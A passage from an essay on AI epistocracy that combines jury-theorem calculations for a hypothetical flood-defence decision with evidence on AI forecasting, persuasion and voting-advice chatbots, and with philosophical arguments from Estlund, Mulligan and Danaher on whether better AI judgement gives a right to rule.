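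The limit of 84% comes from decisions on which competence falls below one half. The jury theorem then works in reverse, so a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong. At a competence of 0.45, a majority of 1,001 voters is right less than once in a thousand decisions. In the model, misleading shared evidence pushes competence below one half on about one decision in six. A very large electorate gets nearly all of those decisions wrong and nearly all the others right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general version of this result, a jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in which the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth as the electorate grows.

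The same limit appears when a correlated group is converted into an equivalent number of independent judges. For experts who estimate a quantity, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives this number as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.01, it can never exceed 100. A city of any size would then be equivalent to about 100 independent residents, and 101 independent residents are right about 84% of the time.

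Correlation can also arise because people influence each other. *Emergence of Collective Accuracy in Socially Connected Networks* (2024) obtains the same kind of vote distribution by letting every voter influence every other. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), voters either keep their opinion or copy a random neighbour, some of whom are zealots. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy again approaches a limit that depends on a beta distribution. In *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (1996), Berg found that adding voters does not always make the majority more accurate when the correlation between pairs of voters is fairly strong.

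Small changes in correlation or competence can reverse the comparison with the AI. If the correlation were below about 0.004, a large enough electorate with an average competence of 0.55 would beat a system that is right 95% of the time. If the correlation stayed at 0.01 but average competence rose to 0.60, the majority of a very large electorate would be right about 98% of the time and would also beat the system. Nobody can work out either quantity from an election result, and both probably differ between decisions about flood defences and decisions about foreign policy.

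In a passage quoted on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, Jason Brennan argues that citizens' errors do not cancel out if they are systematic, and that a democracy will almost certainly get the wrong answer if its citizens' average competence is below one half. The mathematics is correct, but competence depends on the kind of question. The same electorate might be above one half on whether its schools are failing and below it on what caused a recession. To use the point against voting in general, Brennan would have to show that voters do worse than chance on most of the questions they decide.

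### Large majorities against the AI

If the city had to leave each decision entirely to the AI or entirely to the majority, the shared-error model would favour the AI, which is right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the majority. The vote can still be useful, though, because its margin is informative. A narrow result suggests that the shared evidence was of little help, while a lopsided one suggests that it pointed strongly in one direction, which is more often the right one.

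In this model, if a share s of a very large electorate supports an option, the vote alone gives odds of (s / (1 − s))^9.9 to 1 that the option is better. A majority of 55% gives odds of about 7 to 1, and a majority of 60% gives about 55 to 1. The AI's judgement alone gives odds of 19 to 1. So if the AI recommends the barrier, the city should build it when 55% of residents vote to move the district, but should move the district when 60% do. The vote and the AI's judgement balance when a little over 57% vote to move it.

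Out of 1,000 decisions, the AI alone would get 950 right. If a majority of 57.4% or more could overrule it, voters would correct about 16 of its mistakes and reverse about 6 of its correct decisions, leaving 960 right. These voters improve on a system that is much more accurate than any one of them, as did the council that used its veto sparingly.

The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the voters'. If the AI learned from the same newspapers and official reports as the residents, it will tend to be wrong when they are. A vote against the AI would then need to be more lopsided to outweigh its judgement, because evidence clear enough to lead most residents to the right answer would rarely have misled the AI. But the residents might know things that no training data contain, such as which streets already flood after ordinary rain, and their disagreement would then deserve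 the full weight the calculation gives it.

### When most voters ask the same AI

Suppose now that some residents ask the AI how to vote and follow its recommendation, instead of making up their own minds. This looks sensible for each of them because it raises their chance of being right from 55% to 95%, but their votes then all repeat the same judgement.

Grofman and colleagues describe Guillermo Owen's model of this, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. In their example, the leader and the voters each have a 60% chance of being right on their own, and each voter has a 20% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, only the 80% who vote independently can be right, and 60% of them are, so 48% of all voters are right. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, so even with a million voters it is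 right no more often than one person.

If independent voters have a competence of 0.55, it takes fewer copiers to change the result. When the AI is wrong and more than one voter in eleven copies it, the rest can no longer produce a majority for the right option. A large electorate that would have been right almost every time without the AI is then right only 95% of the time, as often as the AI.

When voters already share errors, copying the AI instead makes the majority more accurate. If a fifth of a very large electorate in the shared-error model copied the AI, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, up from 84%. The city would make better decisions, but they would be almost the same ones it would get by asking the AI without holding a referendum.

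The vote total might still contain useful information that majority rule ignores. Suppose again that a fifth of voters copy the AI and the rest vote independently. The AI's recommendation would win about 64% of the vote when it was right and about 56% when it was wrong. It would win either way, but anyone who knew how many people had copied it could tell from the smaller margin that it was wrong. A simpler remedy would be to poll residents before the AI published its recommendation.

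Asking an AI for information is different from copying its recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about deliberation, which makes people's judgements more alike because they share sources, but usually also makes each person more competent. A resident who asks the AI how high the river rose in past floods, and then decides how much the neighbourhood matters, learns from the AI but still makes the decision. But if the AI's figures are wrong, they will mislead everyone who uses them.

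### Whether diversity beats ability

Another argument for including many people is that they can help find good solutions before a vote. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that became famous under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It gives conditions under which a randomly picked group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals.

For example, suppose the flood city has four possible plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The best engineer can turn plan 1 or 2 into plan 3 but can't improve plan 3. A local shopkeeper can't improve plan 1 or 2 but can turn plan 3 into plan 4. Starting from a random plan and working alone, the engineer reaches an average of 3.25 points and the shopkeeper 2.75. Ten engineers who think like the first still get stuck at plan 3, but the engineer and the shopkeeper together always reach plan 4.

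Hong and Page assume that no single solver always finds the best solution, and that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best. Solvers pass the problem around until nobody can improve the solution, and everyone recognises an improvement when they see it. The pool is also so large that the best individuals drawn from it are effectively copies of one another. Their paper also simulates solvers searching for the highest point on a ring by trying jumps of fixed lengths. Teams of the best solvers often lost to random teams because the best solvers used similar jumps.

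The political theorist Hélène Landemore built part of her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) on this result. She argues that including many people is an easy and reliable way to bring different perspectives into a discussion, so for political problems the number of participants can matter more than their individual ability. In her account, inclusive deliberation finds good options and majority rule then chooses between them. The jury theorem is one of her reasons to trust that choice.

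In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is mathematically trivial and gives no support to general claims about diversity. The example of the four plans shows why. If somebody can always improve on an imperfect plan, a group that includes everybody will reach the best plan. If the top experts are all copies of one person, a team of them does no better than that person. The theorem's conclusion nearly restates these two assumptions, and it cannot show that real experts are alike or that real citizens have the missing ideas. In the passage that Kling quotes, Brennan argues that citizens lack this kind of diversity because they share the same mistaken model of the world.

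Thompson's criticism seriously weakens Landemore's argument if the theorem is supposed to prove that large groups beat experts. It matters less for the modest claim that people who are worse overall can supply an idea the best person lacks, since one example is enough to establish that. If an AI always found the best plan by itself, it would violate the theorem's first assumption, and residents could not improve on its plan. An AI that sometimes got stuck could still use help, and residents who think differently would help it more than a thousand copies of itself.

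Even where the theorem applies, it does not support voting. It assumes that the solvers agree on what counts as an improvement, but residents may disagree about whether a cheaper plan that clears the district is an improvement. The theorem does not show how to settle such disagreements. Majority voting may not settle them either, because with three or more options, each can lose a majority vote to another.

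### When votes add nothing

The previous section's weak conclusion, that most people's votes add nothing to the quality of decisions, does not follow even if an AI decides better than each voter and better than the majority. In the shared-error model, the AI is right 95% of the time and the majority 84%, but occasionally using the votes to overrule the AI removes a fifth of its mistakes.

The weak conclusion is true if the voters are only as accurate as a coin toss, since their optimal weight is then zero. It's also true if they are too few to outweigh the AI even when they all disagree with it, or if enough of them copy the AI that a simple majority always picks its answer. If voters do worse than chance, their optimal weight is negative. A city that knew which questions they got wrong could then improve its decisions by doing the opposite of what they voted for, but in practice it would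 rarely know this.

The formal results give more support to a related claim, that most people's votes add very little to the votes of everyone else. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand residents chosen at random are right 83% of the time, and the whole city could not do better than 84%. With no correlation, the thousand are right more than 99.9% of the time. For accuracy alone, the city has almost no reason to hold a referendum when it could ask a random panel, with or without AI. Anyone who wants the remaining residents to vote too needs a reason other than accuracy.

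## What AI judges better than most people today

The AI that got 95% of decisions right in those calculations was hypothetical. Researchers test real systems on separate parts of political judgement, and the results differ a lot between parts. When a resident of the flood city thinks carefully about the barrier, she forecasts what each plan would do, weighs the evidence and perhaps comes up with a better plan. She also argues with her neighbours, decides what matters most, and knows what moving would mean for her own family.

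### Forecasting events

Forecasting is the easiest kind of judgement to test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

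In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters did better. Beating that median is harder than beating most individuals, because the median of a group is usually more accurate than most of its members. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an average of 49 members of the public answered each question. Its own system also did much better than the public, although the paper calls ForecastBench a relatively easy benchmark.

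In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

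Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better than individuals. Some of the questions from prediction platforms were also close to data look-ups, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about copying is important. When the researchers showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. A system that repeats the market price gets much of its accuracy from the people who trade there, and there is no market on the flood city's barrier for it to copy.

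Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus compare AI with people forecasting at the same time. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

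Metaculus also runs a separate contest between bots and its Pros, forecasters with strong records. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads are too small to distinguish from chance. In the summer, four individual Pros still ranked above every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by about 12 points. These results support trusting the best systems much more than trusting AI forecasters in general.

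*Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model make economic forecasts as 2,368 invented personas, and found the model's accuracy very similar to that of the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters. But the comparison starts in 2013, so the model may have learned many of the outcomes in training. Forecasting tournaments on future events avoid this problem.

Few voters are superforecasters, so the dispute over whether AI has reached parity with superforecasters hardly affects the claim that AI forecasts better than most people. The dispute matters much more to whether any system meets Donahue's definition of AI epistocracy.

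The evidence mostly concerns the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while the flood barrier has to last fifty years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, though nobody has had time to test this properly. The best humans and AIs also get some subjects wrong in the same way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that both have underestimated AI progress every year.

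### Evidence and the effects of policies

Forecasting results also give indirect evidence of how well AI weighs sources, since a forecaster has to find them and decide how much each should count. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. The forecaster estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, which is time most voters would never spend studying a flood barrier.

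Reading more sources does not guarantee better judgement of their worth. The same author finds that AI agents are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecast about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain a rate cut was coming, while the market and the AI still put the odds lower.

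To choose a policy, the city also needs conditional forecasts of what would happen if it built the barrier and what would happen if it moved the district. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

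Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Towns with flood barriers may have more floods than towns without them, because the towns most at risk build barriers. An AI that learned this pattern could correctly predict more floods in towns with barriers, but a city would be wrong to conclude that barriers cause floods. The city needs a causal forecast, which compares the same town with and without a barrier.

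Randomised trials make causal forecasts easier to check, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results came out in 2026. Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra on the 862 questions from papers released since May, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be less than one point.

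Most of the effects were small, so even a simple forecast would have a small error. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gives a median error of 0.082. The models did clearly better than that, and most of them also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. She did not ask people to forecast the same results, so the study cannot show that AI forecasts better than people.

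In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a much older model than today's, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, making it at least as accurate as human forecasters. But a survey experiment measures how people's answers change after they read something. A model that predicts this well might still be poor at predicting what happens to rents when a city demolishes a district.

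In both studies, researchers had already designed the interventions. Designing a policy also means thinking of options, such as raising the houses on stilts, and knowing whether local builders could do the work. These studies give a city good reason to ask an AI what a job-training programme would achieve, if it resembles programmes that economists have already tested, but much less reason to let the AI decide which schemes the residents see.

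### Persuading people

AI systems are now more persuasive than most people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

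| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

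In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked with AI gave an average of 21 pence more, while those who talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave just under 7 pence more.

Speed and length explain much of the difference. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable factual claims, and that number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of its claims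 that were inaccurate.

Among the participants the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. One conversation years before a referendum would probably change few votes, but an AI that residents consulted every week might have more influence.

These results don't show that the AI judged the policies well, because it was assigned a position to defend before each conversation. Suppose an AI told half the flood city that the barrier was best and the other half that moving was best. Each half would probably shift towards the plan it heard defended, and if one plan was better, half the city would be more likely to choose the worse one. The results also suggest that it is hard to check an AI's judgement by talking to it. If residents can't tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate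 ones, their agreement is poor evidence that it was right.

### Moral and everyday advice

Studies of moral advice often measure its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers varied which side the advice took, whether it came with an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice affected people's judgements even without a justification. That is a reason to worry about relying on chatbots for moral advice, but the experiment did not measure whether the advice was correct.

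*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) comes closer to measuring quality. Expert raters compared AI and human replies to people who had asked online for advice about their well-being. They scored the replies on qualities such as clarity, likely effectiveness, tone and sycophancy. They also had to imagine the person following the advice for several months. Expert opinion is useful on a subject like sleep, where research can show what works, but a high rating still reflects what the experts expected to happen rather than observed results.

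Policy advice can only partly be checked. If an AI recommends a job-training programme because it would raise earnings, researchers can compare its forecast with the results of a trial, much as Vivalt did, but those results can't settle whether the city should have spent the money on older residents who will never work again. Studies that ask only which advice people prefer don't separate whether the forecast is accurate from whom the city should help.

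### Voting advice from chatbots

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data-protection authority tested four well-known chatbots on matching voters' views to parties' positions, a task with a checkable answer. It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools built for this task. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put the same two parties on top in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that the figure for one chatbot was above 80%.

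The chatbots tended to send right-leaning users to the far-right PVV and left-leaning users to the alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the two parties' shares as 30% and 25%. Parties such as the centre-right CDA almost never appeared, even when a user's answers exactly matched their positions, according to The Jakarta Post (2025). The University of Amsterdam (2025) also lists the farmers' party BBB and two smaller parties, SGP and DENK, as practically invisible.

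Matching opinions to party positions takes no deep political insight, yet the chatbots failed at it in the same year that similar models overtook the public at forecasting. Good results on one political task therefore don't reliably predict good results on another. The chatbots also steered many users in the same direction, and errors that run in the same direction do not cancel out in an election. The test is a year old, and newer models may do better, but a city would need to see them pass a similar test before using them to tell residents which candidate shares their views.

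Recent models are fairly consistent when answering forecasting questions. When Vivalt repeated identical forecasting requests, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and 0.99 for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the wording of the instructions also had little effect on accuracy. But consistent answers can still be biased, as when a chatbot recommends the same two parties to everyone.

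### What residents know about themselves

An old argument for giving everyone a say is that people know their own interests best. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. John Dewey later compared citizens to people wearing shoes. The wearer knows best that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In Dewey's comparison, experts or an AI can do much of the work of solving problems, but only after citizens have told them what the problems are.

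Suppose a woman in the riverside district looks after her neighbour's children at night so that their mother can work shifts at the hospital. If the city moves the two families to different streets, the mother may have to give up her job. No property register or flood model includes this arrangement. Hundreds of similar facts, each known to a few people, make up much of what the city would lose with the neighbourhood. These facts change constantly, and even a complete list would not show how much each one matters to the people involved.

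Personal data could reveal some of this. Phone records might show that the children spend every night next door, though not why, or whether another arrangement would suit everyone just as well. Data can also show things that people do not know about themselves. Vivalt mentions work by Raj Chetty and colleagues that uses "digital twins", or statistical copies of people in job training, to predict how they would have fared without it. Similarly, a model trained on data from thousands of relocated families might correctly predict that a family dreading the move would be happy a year later. People are therefore not always the best judges of their own future, though they have a much stronger claim to know their present circumstances and what they care about.

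Predictions about the public as a whole are less useful here. Hewitt and colleagues predicted average effects across samples of Americans, and a model could do that well but still be wrong about a particular family. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Australian university QUT, warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. Predicting accurately how a given citizen would vote matters mainly for AI representatives.

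The most direct method is for an AI to interview every resident for an hour, which the council could never afford with human staff. The woman would probably mention the children if it asked about her week. The city would learn more from that than from her vote, which only records whether she prefers the barrier or the move. But residents who expected their answers to affect their compensation would have a reason to exaggerate, and those who distrusted the system might tell it very little. Some people also work out what they want only after hearing what their neighbours stand to lose. Even if the interviews went well, the AI would rely on what residents know about their own lives, so it would need to keep asking as their lives changed.

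### Where the claim holds

The best AI systems clearly outperform most people at forecasting public events a few months ahead, and they can research a question far faster. They are also more persuasive in text, but that is no reason to give them more power. It is plausible that AI can predict the effects of a policy better than most people when the policy resembles past experiments. It remains unproven that AI is better at inventing policies or judging between values, and an AI still has to learn about residents' own circumstances from the residents. So nobody can yet put a figure like 95% on how often an AI would be right about the whole choice between the barrier and the move.

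Scores in mathematics and coding do not fill this gap. They are some evidence of general reasoning ability, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* cites the fact that language models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics as one reason for taking AI forecasters more seriously. But the weak results on conditional forecasts and the Dutch voting advice show that an AI's abilities can carry over unevenly to political questions. Mathematicians and programmers also mostly agree on what counts as a correct answer, which the residents of the flood city may not.

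## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Suppose an AI system judged public questions, including the choice between the barrier and the move, better than the flood city's residents, separately or together. If the system ordered the riverside families to leave, it would probably be right, but they could still ask why that obliges them to obey.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to having a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006).

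Doctors are the most obvious experts to whom people defer, and Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who is certain, and right, that a woman needs an operation has no right to perform it if she refuses. Most people have never consented to their government, so a wise government cannot justify its power in the same way.

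To get from better judgement to a right to rule, an epistocrat could add the principle that whoever knows best what should be done may force others to do it. Estlund asks what this would mean if Catholics were right about what the law should be. They would be entitled to rule everyone else, and if they were powerful enough, they would not have to convince anyone else. He thinks the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. The same objection applies to an AI, because its right to give orders would depend only on its being correct, even if no resident had any reason to believe that it was.

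Estlund therefore requires that political power have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view can be qualified and still be mistaken. Atheists' views qualify even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", so a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Crazy or vicious points of view do not qualify. *Why Not Epistocracy?* gives the examples of someone who rejects a constitution because it does not make him king, and someone who thinks it gives too much power to the fairies. Estlund does not say exactly what disqualifies a point of view.

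Estlund's hardest case is education. He accepts that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, and that nobody could reasonably deny this. But it does not follow that better-educated citizens should have extra votes. They may share a bias that outweighs the benefit of their education, and other citizens can reasonably suspect this without being able to name the bias. Estlund thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the proposal, whether or not the suspicion is true.

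The flood city can check the AI's forecasts but not the weight it gives to a neighbourhood. A resident could therefore reasonably doubt the AI's judgement of the whole choice, even if the doubt is mistaken, as we suppose here. So on Estlund's view, the city could rely on the forecasts but could not give the AI the final say.

Estlund's objection would not rule out government by AI for ever, because it would no longer apply if a system's superiority became so obvious that only crazy or vicious people could deny it. Estlund points out that Aristotle made a similar concession. Aristotle thought that the wisest few usually decide better together with others, but that a person so wise that consulting anyone else would only do harm ought to rule. Donahue's own objection to AI epistocracy, that it leaves a people too little chance to achieve anything morally worthwhile together, would still apply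 to such a ruler.

### Why a mistaken vote can bind

Because of his coin-toss objection, Estlund cannot say that a vote has authority simply by being fair. He compares democracy to trial by jury. If a jury acquits a guilty person, the neighbours still have a duty not to punish that person themselves, and if it convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer still may not release them. The verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but it would not if juries decided at random. Evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials reasonably good at finding the truth, and Estlund thinks this general tendency gives each verdict its authority.

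He calls the equivalent view of democracy epistemic proceduralism. On this view, a democratic law binds people because of the procedure that produced it, partly because that procedure tends to produce good decisions. The procedure must do better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate. If residents can reasonably doubt that the AI is better, its 11-point lead over the majority in the shared-error model gives it no authority over them, although it gives anyone who trusts the AI a good reason to believe what it says.

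Most people have not consented to democracy any more than to epistocracy. Estlund answers that someone who would be wrong to refuse consent can have the same obligations as someone who has given it. He argues that people in a society without courts would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system, and that the same holds for democracy. A supporter of AI government could borrow this argument, since refusing a much better judge might also be wrong if it meant more drownings. Estlund can resist this only by insisting that people may refuse a procedure whose merits they can reasonably doubt, so his case still depends on the acceptability test.

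### Whether the test defeats democracy too

Majorities also coerce people who disagree with them. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that economists who stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be stopping those voters from bossing consumers around. He added that if it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, it is more arrogant to give them without knowing better. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund granted that majorities are bosses and that some bosses are legitimate. He therefore has to explain why a majority can pass his test and experts cannot.

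Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that there is no such difference. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government fails if it would also defeat every other plausible form. He then applies Estlund's suspicion about the educated to the electorate. Even if large numbers of voters have the advantage that the jury theorem describes, a reasonable person could believe that shared biases outweigh it. Mulligan cites Caplan's finding that voters underestimate the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners, and studies suggesting that racism lost Barack Obama many votes in 2008. He argues that if a suspicion of hidden bias is enough to rule out extra votes for graduates, evidence of actual bias should also rule out equal votes.

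Estlund defends equal voting as the default because unequal voting needs an additional justification. In a passage that Mulligan quotes, he says that unequal voting leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". A voter who loses under majority rule is subject to the majority only on that decision and may be in the majority on the next.

Mulligan answers that if power needs a justification, the default should be no government at all. He adds that Americans already live under officials they cannot control, since federal agencies write binding rules without having to follow the public's wishes. The point about agencies is fairly weak, because voters choose the president who appoints their heads. The point about the default is stronger, but it establishes less than Mulligan needs, because if the city must have some way of deciding, equal votes at least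 avoid ranking the residents by wisdom. The persistent minority in the riverside district may be a bigger problem for Estlund. The rules don't permanently subject those families to their neighbours, but that will mean little to them if they lose every vote about their own homes.

Mulligan also thinks that a reasonable objection needs some evidence, and that Estlund accepts mere conjecture. This stricter standard would do little for the case for rule by today's AI. The Dutch data-protection authority found that chatbots kept steering voters to the same two parties, so a citizen who suspects that a system has political biases has some evidence.

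Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, makes a similar complaint and adds two cases. Nearly everyone accepts that children should not vote, even though an adult electorate may neglect schools and spend too much on the diseases of old age. If possible bias is enough to rule out extra votes for the educated, it should also rule out a minimum voting age. He then imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund does not count the Nazi point of view as qualified, so his test would let a small group of decent people rule the rest. The test therefore blocks rule by experts only where the people excluded from power hold views that deserve respect. The residents of the flood city hold such views, so Estlund's conclusion is still useful here.

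### Why the better judge may get worse results

Lippert-Rasmussen offers his own reason for denying that expertise brings authority, which applies even if no one doubts the expert. People may carry out a decision more willingly if they helped make it, so the options open to an expert can be worse than those open to voters.

For example, suppose that if everyone cooperated, moving the district would be worth 100 points to the city and building the barrier would be worth 80. If the AI gave the order, resentment and lawsuits would reduce the move to 60 and the barrier to 70, so the AI could achieve at most 70, however good its judgement. Residents who voted for the barrier and then cooperated would get 80, even though the move was the better plan in principle.

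An AI that understood this would recommend a referendum, so the example is compatible with trusting the AI completely. The argument also depends on how people react. If residents came to accept the AI's orders as readily as they accept election results, it would give them no reason to keep voting.

Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert has authority over someone only if following the expert makes up for that person's own difficulty in judging and acting well. Following the expert doesn't do this if working out what the expert requires is just as difficult. He also thinks that in a society with many different outlooks, citizens may have reason to follow different experts or none. A test on past floods might convince the whole city to use the same forecaster. But a resident who cares most about keeping communities together and one who cares most about low taxes may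 have reason to consult different AIs about the whole plan. Neither AI would then have general authority over the city.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's objection to government by algorithm applies even to systems everyone admires. He distinguishes the worry that governments collect personal data in secret from the worry he calls opacity, that their systems work in ways people cannot understand. He argues that a legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, which threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

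He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. Traditionally, people stocked shelves by putting similar things together, so anyone who knew the scheme could find an item. Under what Amazon calls chaotic storage, every item gets a barcode and an algorithm assigns it to whichever shelf has space, so very different products end up next to each other. Workers filling an order must follow a route the algorithm plots. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, and the workers know its purpose, but they could not find their way around without the algorithm.

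A city could gradually reach a similar point. It might start with software that ranks drains for repair, then let other programs use that ranking to decide insurance rates, building permits and compensation. Residents would know that the system was meant to reduce flood losses, but none of them could say why one street got a wall and the next did not, and perhaps no official could either.

Danaher thinks that when a government uses a system to coerce citizens, it must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code, in order to respect them as moral equals. Knowing the system's general purpose is not enough. He gives three reasons why this is hard. Companies keep their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies hide theirs so that people cannot game them. Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which their programmers often cannot explain.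 And each new algorithm interacts with many others, so someone who understood it perfectly might still not understand the result.

Human government is also hard to follow. Nobody understands the reasons for every law that binds them, and most people rely on experts to explain tax rules or medical regulations. Danaher calls this a compromise that society should improve on if it can, and he expects algorithms to make it worse. His argument is therefore best read as a comparison, in which an AI system whose reasons residents could question would be less of a threat than a council that decided in private.

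### Resisting or adapting

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist such systems, even by sabotage. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the devices that feed data to algorithms are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also doubts that it would be right. Smart electricity grids make better use of renewable energy, and algorithms can find patterns of tax evasion that short-staffed authorities miss. Someone who blocks these systems to preserve participation has to justify the loss of energy and tax revenue, and also the loss of fairness if automated decisions would have been less prejudiced.

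Danaher then considers four ways of keeping the algorithms while preserving people's role. The most familiar is human review. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. The scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed telling people when an algorithm has targeted them, letting them see the evidence and its logic, and allowing an appeal to a court or another impartial body. Danaher argues that some systems may be too complex for anyone to review. He adds that where review is possible, ordinary citizens and judges would depend on specialists to explain what the system had done, which would give power to a new group of experts.

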